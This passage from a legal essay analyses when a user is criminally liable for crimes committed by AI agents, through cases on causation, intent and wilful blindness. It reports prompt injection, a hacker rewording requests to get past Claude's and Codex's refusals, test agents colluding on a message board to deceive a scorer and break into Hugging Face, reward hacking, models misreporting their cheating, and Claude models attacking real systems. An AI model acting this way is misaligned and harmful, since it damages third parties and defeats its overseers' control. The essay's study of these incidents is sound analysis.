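The link to a person breaks most clearly when someone else commits a different crime from the one that person had in mind. In *R v Rafferty* (2007), three men attacked a fourth on a beach. Rafferty left with the victim's bank card to try it at a cash machine, and while he was away the others drowned the man in the sea. The Court of Appeal quashed Rafferty's conviction for manslaughter. LCCSA's *R v Andrew Paul Rafferty* (2007), a case note from an association of London criminal solicitors, records that the drowning was an intervening act "fundamentally different" from what he had contemplated.

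The manager can't simply rely on that decision when his agent wipes the server, because Rafferty's companions were responsible adults who freely decided to kill, and the agent is not a responsible adult. In England, then, the instruction probably remains a cause of the wiping, and the defence would do better to argue that he never intended it. In Germany, the wiping would probably count as outside his plan. An American court might consider it foreseeable, since intruders try to hide what they have done. He would have a better case if the agent had used the rival's server to attack a hospital.

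A civil dispute could easily depend on the same distinction between a surprising method and a different undertaking. Yao describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. He had asked for access to the event and left the agent to decide how to get it. For Yao, the crucial question is whether a large payment was part of the plan Heyneman shared with the agent or a method the agent chose without proposing it to him. But a civil court can divide a loss between several parties, whereas a criminal court has to convict or acquit each one.

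### Instructions planted by a stranger

Agents read web pages, emails and documents while they work, and they can mistake text in those sources for instructions. An attacker can exploit this by hiding commands where an agent is likely to find them, which security researchers call prompt injection. Suppose that in version C the agent is looking for public information about the rival's customers and opens a page with invisible text. The text contains a password for the rival's server and instructions to copy the server's files and send them to an address abroad. The agent follows the instructions.

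In English law, the stranger's act breaks the chain of causation between the manager and the break-in. Hart and Honoré described a second person who freely exploits a situation created by someone he is not acting with, and the stranger fits that description closely. It makes no difference that the agent followed the instruction, because the choice that matters is the stranger's. He is now using the agent as a tool. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act covers him too, even though he has never heard of the manager.

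The foreseeability test is worse for the manager. Hidden instructions are a familiar danger, and a court could find that such an attack was foreseeable when he let an agent browse the web with access to his accounts. The comparison with *Empress* is even closer, since he left something hazardous where any passing stranger could misuse it. But this would establish only causation. He asked for public information and did not know about the hidden instructions, so a charge of intentional hacking would fail whichever test the court used.

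The manager in version A is in a different position because he wanted a break-in. If the hidden text diverts his agent from the rival to a hospital, the stranger has caused the intrusion at the hospital, and English law treats this as the stranger's free and informed act. The manager is still answerable for what he set out to do to the rival. If the page only lists a working password for the rival's server, the agent has found a convenient way to carry out the manager's order. The stranger has not diverted the agent, and the break-in is the result the manager asked for.

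Cases in between will be harder. A stranger's hidden instruction might tell the agent to delete the rival's backups once it has copied the list. Both the manager's order, which put the agent on the server, and the stranger's instruction are then factual causes of the deletion. An English court would probably hold only the stranger responsible for it, because he made the last free human choice. An American court could hold both responsible if it thought such interference was foreseeable.

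### Many agents and one result

Harm can also come from several agents whose tasks are mostly harmless on their own. One agent lists the rival's employees, another finds the format of their email addresses, a third drafts a friendly message about a new staff portal, and a fourth sends it. An employee types a password into the fake portal, and a fifth agent logs in. An honest marketing department might have ordered any of these tasks except the login.

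If one user started all five agents, the division of work makes little difference to causation. A prosecutor compares what happened with what would have happened without the user's instruction. It doesn't matter that a sixth agent would have logged in if the fifth had crashed, because the sixth would also have been working for the user. None of the agents is a responsible person, so none of their choices breaks the chain under *Kennedy*. The employee's choice to type in the password doesn't break it either, because she was deceived about the portal. *Operational Agency* suggests drawing a graph of the humans and AI systems involved and tracing how each influenced the harm. Such a graph could help a jury follow what happened, but the legal question would still be about the people.

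Causation is harder to establish when the agents belong to different people. Suppose the manager's agent stores the employee's password in a shared online workspace, where a stranger's agent finds and uses it. Neither user ordered the whole sequence. If both agents' steps were necessary, both users are factual causes, and a court would have to decide whether the other agent's part was too remote or too abnormal. Under *Kennedy*, the stranger's agent could not break the chain by itself, but the stranger could if he knowingly told it to use the password.

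It is also possible that neither agent was necessary. Two agents from unrelated users may flood the same server at the same moment, each with enough traffic to bring it down. English judges tell juries that a cause need only be more than minimal, as the judge did in Field's trial. The US Supreme Court was stricter in *Burrage v. United States* (2014). A man had died after taking heroin with several other drugs, and experts could not say that he would have lived without the heroin. The court held that contributing to his death was not enough, at least where the heroin would not have been deadly by itself. A user whose agent added a little traffic to a flood that would have brought the server down anyway could likewise argue that contributing is not enough.

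### Calling the agent back

Suppose the manager in version A changes his mind and tells the agent to stop, but it copies the list anyway. The High Court of Australia considered a similar case in *White v Ridley* (1978). White had arranged for an airline to carry a box from Singapore to Australia without disclosing that it contained cannabis. He later asked the airline not to send the box, but it still arrived. A majority upheld his conviction for importing the drug.

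Justice Gibbs regarded the airline as an innocent agent. In his view, someone who has set an innocent agent to work must withdraw the instruction in time and do what he reasonably can to undo its effect. If he does both and the agent still goes ahead, the agent's later act may no longer count as his. White had asked for the box back without saying that it contained cannabis. If he had told the airline, it would presumably not have flown the box.

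The comparison helps the manager only a little. Besides sending a message, he can usually close the program, disconnect the computer or change the passwords the agent is using. If he types "stop" and leaves while the agent keeps running, he has not done what he reasonably could. A message is even less likely to be enough in a long job, because the agent may have started other agents that never receive it, or may lose the instruction when it condenses its record of the session. An agent that ignores a stop command has not made the kind of free choice that would relieve the manager of responsibility.

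If the agent is a tool, the manager may have even less room to withdraw. A person who lights a fuse and then shouts a warning has still caused the explosion if nobody hears him. Courts have been readier to let people withdraw from a plan they share with others, because withdrawing a request can change another person's reasons for acting, and a fuse has no reasons. An AI agent falls somewhere between a person and a fuse, since it responds to words but may not do so reliably. A court could reasonably ask whether the manager had grounds to trust the means he chose to stop it.

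German law offers him a different incentive, because someone who voluntarily prevents a crime from being completed escapes punishment for the attempt, even if he came very close to success. If the agent copies the list anyway, the person's change of heart normally affects only his sentence. In Britain, it may be too late by the time he tries to stop the agent, because on a literal reading of section 1 he committed the offence when he sent the first instruction.

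## How much must the person have foreseen?

The manager in version A knows what he is trying to stop when he types "stop". In version B, he told the agent to get the rival's customer list and said he didn't care how, and he may have had no idea that it would break into the rival's server. A prosecutor can probably show that his instruction caused the break-in, so the trial would mostly be about what he was thinking when he sent it.

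People could type those words in several states of mind. One manager means "break in if you have to". Another thinks a break-in is quite possible and doesn't mind. A third thinks of it but assumes a well-known commercial agent would refuse. A fourth, preparing for Monday's sales meeting, may never think of it.

| What the manager was thinking | Intent | Conditional intent | Recklessness | Negligence |
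|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Break in if you have to" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "It may break in, and that's fine" | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "It could break in, but it will refuse" | No | Not if he seriously trusted it to refuse | Yes, if the risk was still substantial | Possibly |
| Nothing about a break-in | No | No | No | Possibly |

For hacking, only intent and conditional intent matter much. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intent, but German law accepts conditional intent. A manager who thought a break-in was possible and accepted it is therefore guilty in Germany but probably not in the United States.

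### Intending a break-in only if necessary

When Congress revised the CFAA in 1986, it replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the provision on obtaining information. The Senate committee explained that the conduct or its result had to be the person's conscious objective. The manager's objective was to get the list, which does not mean he or she wanted a break-in, unless a break-in was practically the only way to get it.

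It is different if the manager wanted the agent to break in as a fallback when public sources failed. In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), a gunman who stole cars from their drivers testified that he would have used the gun if anyone had resisted. The federal carjacking law required an intent to kill or seriously injure, and he had shot nobody. The Supreme Court held that an intention to harm the drivers if necessary was enough. By the same reasoning, the manager intended the break-in. American and English lawyers sometimes call this conditional intent, but it is narrower than the German concept, because the person has already decided to commit the crime if necessary.

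The prosecutor would have to prove that decision from the circumstances, and without such evidence a jury would be guessing. "I don't care how" would start to sound like permission if the manager had spent a week failing to find the list in public sources and had told a colleague that the only copy was on the rival's server.

### Accepting the risk

A German prosecutor needs to prove more than awareness, but not a decision of that kind. In 1955 the BGH considered the case of two men who had planned to rob an acquaintance. They had decided against choking him unconscious with a leather belt because it might kill him, and hit him with a sandbag instead. When the sandbag burst, they used the belt after all, and he died. The BGH held that they had accepted his death even though they would have preferred him to live. So the manager can't escape liability by showing that he would have preferred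 a lawful source.

He has a better defence if he relied on the agent to refuse. Commercial agents refuse some requests to hack, which gives him a reason for trust that he would not have had with a hired burglar. A court would ask whether he really relied on a refusal, and he would find that hard to claim if he had already watched the agent guess a password.

He must also have accepted the risk while he could still prevent the harm. In 2016 two men raced their cars through central Berlin, and one of them hit another car and killed its driver. The BGH quashed their murder convictions in 2018 because, on the trial court's findings, they had accepted a fatal crash only when it was too late to avoid one. After a retrial, it upheld the conviction of the man who hit the car. The manager usually has more time than a racing driver. If he understands an hour into the job that the agent is attacking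 a server, he can still stop it. Coco argues that a user can be liable for deliberately failing to stop an AI system if he realises it is breaking the law and has a duty to stop it. A prosecutor would have difficulty establishing that duty.

Recklessness matters more for damage done after a break-in. Another part of the CFAA punishes someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly damages it. If the manager in version A knew that the agent might wipe the server and went ahead, this provision could cover the wiping. It doesn't help against the manager in version B, because the prosecutor must still prove that he intended the access. "I don't care" is also poor evidence of recklessness by itself, since a person can be indifferent to the method without having noticed any particular danger.

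### Not wanting to know

The manager might say that he never knew how the agent got the list, and a prosecutor might answer that the manager took care not to find out. The US Supreme Court set the modern test for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). SEB, a French company, had an American patent on a deep fryer whose outer surface stayed cool. A Hong Kong supplier owned by Global-Tech bought one of the fryers and copied it. The supplier then asked an American lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, without telling him that it was a copy, and he found no problem. It sold its fryers to American companies, which resold them in the United States.

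The court held that the supplier was liable for inducing infringement only if it knew that the sales infringed a patent. Ignoring a known risk was not enough, but wilful blindness counted as knowledge. Wilful blindness requires that the defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The supplier met both requirements. This was a civil case, but the court took the doctrine from criminal law, and federal courts have since used its test in criminal trials.

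Switching off an agent's approval requests could be a deliberate step of this kind, but people usually do it to avoid interruptions. The timing of the change and the wording of any instruction would matter. According to the security site HEAL Security, a hacker told his coding agent to "attempt all three targets, I authorize all commands, don't prompt me". The prosecutor wouldn't need the doctrine in his case, because he already knew he was attacking computers, but a similar message from the manager would be useful evidence.

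The doctrine also concerns existing facts, and the break-in had not happened when the manager sent his instruction, so he could not have been deliberately ignoring it. But he could have deliberately avoided finding out whether the list was publicly available. If he strongly suspected that the only copy was on the rival's private server and deliberately didn't check, a court could treat him as knowing that it was, and therefore as knowing that the agent could get the list only by breaking in.

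Wilful blindness fits long-running jobs better. In *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, Peterson and Nolette (2025) imagine a struggling hospital that uses an agent to bill the US government. Its managers tell the agent to maximise receipts and obey the law. After several months, the agent decides the hospital won't survive without more money and starts using billing codes that inflate the charges. Federal health care fraud requires a person to act "knowingly and willfully". Peterson and Nolette, who work as defence lawyers for companies, conclude that at worst somebody was negligent in not catching the errors.

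They are right about the case they describe. But the false bills accumulate while the agent works, so there are facts someone could avoid learning. If a finance director saw receipts jump without any increase in patients, suspected the reason and cancelled the audit, a prosecutor could argue wilful blindness about every later bill.

### What the Rome Statute requires

Article 30 of the Rome Statute applies unless another rule provides otherwise, and it requires more for a conviction than German law does. A person must mean to engage in the conduct. For a consequence, such as the death of civilians, the person must either mean to cause it or be "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". The article uses "will" rather than "may", and Coco reports that ICC judges require a high degree of certainty. If the standard applied to hacking, the manager in version B would be acquitted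 unless he wanted a break-in or thought it practically inevitable.

A general who sends an autonomous weapon into a city, knowing it has mistaken civilians for fighters before, is in a similar position. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated recklessness as enough for the war crime of attacking civilians, and Coco thinks the general could be guilty as a principal under that rule. But under article 30, a few past mistakes would hardly show that he knew the weapon would make another. The case against him would be stronger if he had moved it from the terrain it was trained for to a place where it was bound to fail.

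Scholars also disagree about how much the user of such a system must understand. Some say users should know how it works and how it will behave in different situations. Others say this asks too much, and that a court should consider only what the person knew about the likely effects in the place where he used it. The second view is more workable for AI agents, since even the engineers who build them can't fully explain a particular choice. A manager can know, for example, that an agent tends to try passwords it finds without knowing why.

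### Natural and probable consequences

Some American states have a rule that would spare a prosecutor much of this work. Under this rule, someone who helps with one crime is also guilty of any other crime that was its natural and probable consequence. The test is whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the other crime, even if the helper did not.

In *People v. Luparello*, a California case from 1986, the defendant used words very close to "I don't care how". Thomas Luparello wanted to find a woman who had left him, and told some friends that he wanted the information "at any cost" from Mark Martin, who might know where she was. Martin did not help them, and they shot him dead. The court of appeal upheld Luparello's murder conviction, although he had not asked for a killing and needed Martin alive to get the information. One judge agreed only because earlier decisions bound him. He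 objected that their rule ignored the defendant's state of mind and punished him out of proportion to it.

The main criticism of the rule is that an accomplice can be convicted of murder for failing to foresee what a sensible person would have foreseen, while the person who pulls the trigger must have the state of mind that murder requires. The Model Penal Code rejects the rule and holds an accomplice responsible for a result only if they had the fault that the offence requires for that result. California's legislature abolished the rule for murder in 2018, but other states have kept versions of it.

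Hallevy's proposal to extend the rule to AI might work in version A if the agent wipes the server to hide the break-in. It works much less well in version B, because the rule extends guilt from one crime to another, and the manager asked for a list, which is lawful. Luparello, by contrast, had encouraged at least an assault. A court can't treat the break-in as both the crime the manager ordered and the consequence of that crime. The rule was also made for accomplices, whose guilt depends on a guilty principal, and the agent isn't one. A legislature could write a new rule for AI agents, but a court that applied the old one to them would in effect create an offence of negligent hacking.

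### What *Jogee* changed

English courts never went as far as California, but for three decades they applied a similar rule, which the Privy Council set out in 1984. When two people agreed to commit one crime and one of them committed a further crime, the other was also guilty of it, provided he himself had foreseen that it might happen.

In 2011 Ameen Jogee and Mohammed Hirsi went to a woman's house in Leicester. Hirsi stabbed a man to death there while Jogee stood outside with a bottle, urging him on. The trial judge told the jurors that Jogee was guilty of murder if he had realised that Hirsi might use the knife intending to cause serious harm, and they convicted him.

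In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court held that courts had been wrong since 1984 to treat an accomplice's foresight as enough for guilt. Hirsi could be guilty of murder only if he intended to kill or seriously injure, so it made no sense to convict Jogee of murder for merely foreseeing that Hirsi might. An accomplice must now intend to assist or encourage the crime. Foresight is evidence of that intention, sometimes strong evidence, but cannot replace it. The judges added that an intention can be conditional. Bank robbers, for example, may hope that nobody gets in their way but still intend that one of them will shoot if somebody does. At a new trial, the jury convicted Jogee of manslaughter. Australia's highest court considered the same arguments a few months later, in *Miller v The Queen*, and kept the old rule.

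*Jogee* was about accomplices, so it would apply directly if the manager had given his order to the trainee and she had knowingly hacked the server. With an agent he is the only offender, but the defence would still cite the case to argue that thinking something might happen is different from intending it. The prosecutor could reply that, under the same judgment, the more likely a break-in seemed to the manager, the more readily a jury may infer that he intended one if it proved necessary.

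### How probable is a break-in?

Under the American rule, a "probable" consequence has never had to be more likely than not. The California Supreme Court held in *People v. Medina* (2009) that a consequence need not be a strong probability, and that it is enough if someone might reasonably have contemplated it. Judges estimate this from the circumstances, because an event like the gang fight in *Medina* can't be repeated to measure how often the consequence follows.

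An AI agent given the same job many times may do it differently each time. On one run it might compile the customer list from press releases, and on another it might find a login page and try a password. A prosecutor could therefore give the same model the same instruction a hundred times and count the break-ins, which would be impossible with a human accomplice. The count would only be approximate, because the websites may have changed since the crime and the provider may have altered or withdrawn the model. It would show what the agent tends to do, which is useful for tests based on what a reasonable person would have foreseen, but not for proving what the manager expected.

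Foresight is also harder to judge when a manager repeats an order. Suppose the agent breaks in on one run in twenty. A manager who gives the order once will probably not cause a break-in. If he gives it for each of fifty rivals, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, even though a break-in at any particular rival is still unlikely.

It would go too far to say that the manager intends whichever break-in occurs. A large delivery company knows that its drivers will injure somebody this year, and yet it does not intend the injury. But the company has a good reason for sending out its vans and takes precautions. If the manager knows the figure and has no comparable reason for running the risk, he is plainly reckless, and a German court might well find that he accepted the result. No court has fixed a percentage for a "substantial" risk, and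 none should, because whether a risk is acceptable depends on what the person is trying to achieve.

### Experiments on vague orders

People who give vague orders sometimes hope for something they would rather not ask for. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments that tested something close to this. In the basic task, people watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each number. For each roll, they earned as many cents as the number they reported, so they could earn more by lying.

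Some of the 597 participants in the first study reported the numbers themselves. Others had a simple program report for them, and gave it their instructions in one of three ways:

- They wrote rules, choosing which number the program should report for each possible roll.
- They picked one of three sets of past reports to train it on. One set was honest, one cheated sometimes and one always reported a six.
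- They set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

About 95% of people were honest when they reported for themselves. Honesty fell to about 75% with rules, 50% with training data and 15% with the dial. A second study, in which people could choose whether to delegate, produced nearly the same figures among those who did. Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how explicitly people have to state their dishonesty under each method. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the program to find the lie that they would have to spell out in a rule.

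That looks bad for the manager, but he gave his order in words, and the results for instructions in ordinary language were different. Of 390 people who wrote such instructions, only about a quarter said they had asked for cheating, close to the result for written rules. They also asked for no more cheating from machines than from human assistants. Some instructions hinted at cheating. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) reports that one participant told the machine to do what it thought was right but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

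Independent raters read the instructions less charitably than the people who wrote them did, and thought that about 40% of the instructions asked for cheating. A jury reading "I don't care how" would also be interpreting someone else's instruction, but it would know that a break-in followed.

Köbis and colleagues then compared how people and language models responded to the same instructions. They added a second task, in which participants could keep more of their earnings by hiding income from a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Human assistants carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although obeying would have earned them money. Four models carried out about 95% of those instructions in the die task and 60% in the tax task. An explicit ban at the end of the user's message was the best way to stop the models from cheating. The models, which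 included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents.

The experiments are good evidence that people behave worse when they can leave the dishonest part unsaid. They are weaker evidence about crime, because the participants were playing for cents, the die task had no victim, and nobody risked prison. Turning the dial even one step away from accuracy also counted as partial cheating, which makes the 15% look starker than it is. A prosecutor could use the research to answer the claim that nobody gives vague orders for a bad reason, but a pattern across hundreds of people can't show what one defendant meant.

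One of the additional experiments may be more useful to prosecutors. People saw how different assistants had reported earlier die rolls, then chose one to use. They preferred dishonest assistants, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. If the manager had chosen his agent because a colleague told him that it "gets into anything", the choice would be better evidence of his intentions than the instruction.

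### The amateur who breached 14 companies

A 2026 case involves real break-ins and very short instructions. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes how a friend of the researchers found an intruder on a server and copied his working files. The intruder had put two coding agents there, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The files contained more than 1,000 sessions, with his prompts, the tools the agents used and the models' reasoning, and details of breaches at 14 or more companies.

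He was not an expert, and he wrote prompts such as "recon this" and left Claude to look for exposed services, identify weaknesses, write the attack code and collect the data, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). When Claude or Codex objected, he repeated that he was doing an authorised security test and softened the wording. The logs recorded only ten policy violations, nine from Claude and one from Codex. OALABS notes that he was using older models, which may have been more likely to comply.

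He also asked what the stolen data was worth. In a report titled "Goldmine", Claude ranked the companies by how much ransom each might pay. The agents raised most of their objections at this stage, but he eventually got a list of ways to make money, including extortion and selling access. The logs don't confirm that he made any money. Kashif (2026), in *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies*, adds that he tried and failed to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency.

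His prompts were vague about the method but not about the purpose, so this case is much closer to version A than to version B. He chose computers to attack and told the agents to attack them. Claiming permission he didn't have suggests he knew he needed it, and each new version of the story after a refusal strengthens that inference. Security testers use the same phrases every day, so the words alone prove little, but a real tester could name a client. On the evidence in the logs, he would meet every standard in the table.

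A court would need to handle the logs carefully. The copy of Claude had belonged to a software developer, whose server the intruder had compromised two weeks before he copied it. For a time both men were using it, and the same logs recorded their sessions. OALABS separated the two men's sessions by putting them in chronological order. A defendant in a similar case might say that someone else had typed the worst prompts.

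The manager in version B would have left much less evidence of what he wanted. Nobody asked him about permission, and he told no lies about it. If the log contains one sentence from him and two hundred steps by the agent, it shows in detail how the break-in happened but is weak evidence of his intent.

### Do published test results prove what a user knew?

A prosecutor who finds nothing incriminating in the manager's own words might turn to published tests of AI agents. If agents in those tests often break rules without being asked to, the prosecutor might argue that the manager must have known his own agent could do the same.

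The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal also describes one of the incidents, in which an agent that was supposed to free some storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

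Cheating in this sense covers tampering with a score or crossing a boundary, and most of it would not be a crime. The average also doesn't show how the cheating is spread across scenarios. A model with a rate of 8% might cheat occasionally in every scenario, or always in two and never in the rest. A court can't tell what the figure means for the manager without knowing which scenarios resemble a search for a rival's customers.

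The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports results that are closer to hacking. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models cybersecurity exercises with set limits and ran each model 475 times. GPT-5.4 went outside the limits or broke an explicit rule in 14.1% of runs, and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%. But unlike the agent in version B, these models had been instructed to break into something.

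The rate also depends on how the user words the task. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes agents that wrote code to pass a set of tests. One test was faulty, and an agent could pass it only by writing code that the instructions forbade. Agents working alone did so 7% of the time. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see their teammates' submissions. The difference came from a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents received the same sentence, 44% (30 of 68) cheated.

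Hardly anyone would read that sentence as an invitation to cheat. If it can raise the rate from 7% to 44%, "I don't care how" might raise it too, though the experiment didn't test that. The finding makes it easier for a court to conclude that the manager's wording contributed to the break-in, but harder to conclude that he understood its effect. Researchers needed a controlled experiment to notice this danger, so the manager may not have noticed it, and a person can't be reckless about a danger he hasn't noticed.

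He might have asked the agent afterwards whether it had done anything wrong. Asking would be a sensible precaution and good evidence against wilful blindness, but the answer might mislead him. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time.

A person may also have learned of the risk from other users' complaints. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, 237 of them labelled as unauthorised access and 49 as misuse of credentials. Nobody has verified the reports, an AI classifier assigned the labels, and there is no way to tell how many jobs went without incident. Most of the reports come from sites that programmers read but sales managers generally don't.

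These figures don't prove what the manager knew. Intent, conditional intent and recklessness all depend on his state of mind, so the prosecutor would have to connect the figures to him, for example through a training session he attended or a warning he clicked on. Results published in December can't show what he knew in November, and a new model may have replaced the one he used by the time of the trial. The figures could even help him, since a user who had read that his model cheated in fewer than one run in a hundred would have had reason to trust it.

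Published rates are more useful where the law asks what a reasonable person would have known. They can support a claim of negligence and, once other evidence shows that the defendant was aware of a risk, can help to show that the risk was substantial. They also count for more against people whose job includes reading them. A sales manager can plausibly say he had never heard of the tracker. That claim would not be plausible from a head of IT who used it to compare the models and then, to save money, gave the sales team one that cheated in more than half its runs.

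## Is anyone guilty when nobody asked for the crime?

A head of IT who buys a badly behaved agent to save money may be negligent, but hacking statutes require more than negligence. The sales manager in version C is even less at fault. He asked for a list compiled from public sources, and the agent logged in with a leaked password it found. He neither wanted the login nor thought of it, so he isn't guilty of hacking under American, British or German law.

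That could change if he learns on Monday how the agent got the list and sends it the same request on Tuesday, because he could no longer say that a break-in never occurred to him. A court would then ask the same questions as in version B, such as whether he accepted the risk or had some reason to trust the agent.

A Swiss art project raised a similar problem with a much simpler program. In 2014 artists gave their program, the Random Darknet Shopper, $100 in bitcoin a week to buy random goods from an online black market for delivery to a gallery in St Gallen. Its purchases included ecstasy pills. Prosecutors seized the exhibition but charged nobody, and returned everything except the pills. The artists had a weaker excuse than the manager, because they had chosen a market known for selling drugs. According to the artists, prosecutors accepted that provoking a public debate justified the purchase,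 so nobody had to decide who would otherwise have been guilty.

In 2026, AI laboratories' agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests. The laboratories could not blame a customer, because they were both the users and the operators of the agents.

### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI published a technical report on the intrusion on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

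OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that measure how well a model can attack software. Each one requires the agent to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of secret data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to find out what the models could do. It had therefore asked for hacking, but only against practice targets. Each agent was told to use only the chosen weakness and warned that any other approach would fail.

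Many of the exercises were impossible on those terms. There were 198 that no model has ever solved, and these made up 93% of the exercises that the agents later discussed with each other.

From 7 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and offline. They got online by exploiting previously unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software, which they could also use to leave messages for one another. On the evening of 8 July an agent that had concluded its exercise was impossible posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About 1,200 agents used this message board over the next few days, according to Wijk and colleagues, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran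 on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model with its hacking safeguards turned off.

The agents organised themselves quickly. One with the same exercise as the board's founder but a much larger budget took over the founder's notes and began handing out work. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Some agents acted as recruiters, looking for agents with little budget left and pressing them to try experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own scores but give the other agents useful information.

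Almost none of this was necessary. Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained each flag, so they put most of their effort into deceiving it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and an agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag. Both accounts of why the agents attacked Hugging Face describe an attempt to cheat on the test. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly looking for clues about the scorer, while OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to copy.

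On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials somebody had left exposed online, and shared them on the board. Over the next three days agents ran their own code on 41 of the production workers that process the company's datasets, and gained administrator-level access to part of its network. They downloaded four private code repositories, took data from private datasets, and collected credentials for the company's cloud services and internal messaging. They also misused accounts belonging to customers of two other companies. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) counts more than 17,000 recorded events. Many agents stopped running on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish, so the attack was already fading when Hugging Face cut off the rest the next day.

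The agents wrote in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined anyway, because they expected the research into cheating to be useful and because they tended to help their "peers". Those notes would be excellent evidence of a guilty mind if a human hacker had written them.

### What the staff knew

OpenAI was unaware of the attack as it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), but its staff had seen warnings.

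Around 26 May an internal team saw one agent using an earlier message board and others reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using a message board and exploring the internal network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and told the supplier. It resumed the tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling such incidents did not yet understand that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered.

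Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. On 20 July, after another alarm, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and warned Hugging Face. OpenAI made the connection public on 21 July.

Two other facts bear on what OpenAI could have expected. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that training may have reinforced some of the behaviour, because agents earned rewards after finding ways around their tasks. OpenAI found this by reviewing old records, so it doesn't prove that anyone knew in July. The paper on ExploitGym, published in May, is better evidence. A blog post, *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, notes that OpenAI staff were among its sixteen authors,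 and that GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags in the paper's tests but got credit for only 120, because it obtained the other 90 through weaknesses it was not supposed to use. Readers of the paper could expect agents to ignore the rules of an exercise, although exploiting the wrong weakness in a practice target is very different from attacking another company.

The account of what staff knew comes almost entirely from OpenAI, so a prosecutor would want the staff's emails. OpenAI's agreement with METR covered the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July but not the company's response. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the records, and they expect that some errors remain.

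### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's staff had much less warning. On 30 July, after searching 141,006 test runs, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In August it found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic assessed all four in September. The incidents involved seven runs by four models, and in every run one agent worked alone.

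Each agent had to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a secret. Each was told in its prompt that there was no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up of the tests, which an outside partner had built, left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public Python software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into several accounts but stopped when it concluded that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 went on to enter other people's systems after failing to abandon its task.

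Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. But when researchers edited the Mythos 5 record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model usually went ahead anyway and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents instead to biased reasoning and "recklessness".

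In criminal law, recklessness is a person's state of mind, so a court cannot convict an engineer of it on the basis of the model's behaviour alone. A human tester who honestly believed he was attacking a simulation would have a good defence, but the model's assessment of the target makes no legal difference. Anthropic's staff believed the tests were offline, and that is the important point for the company.

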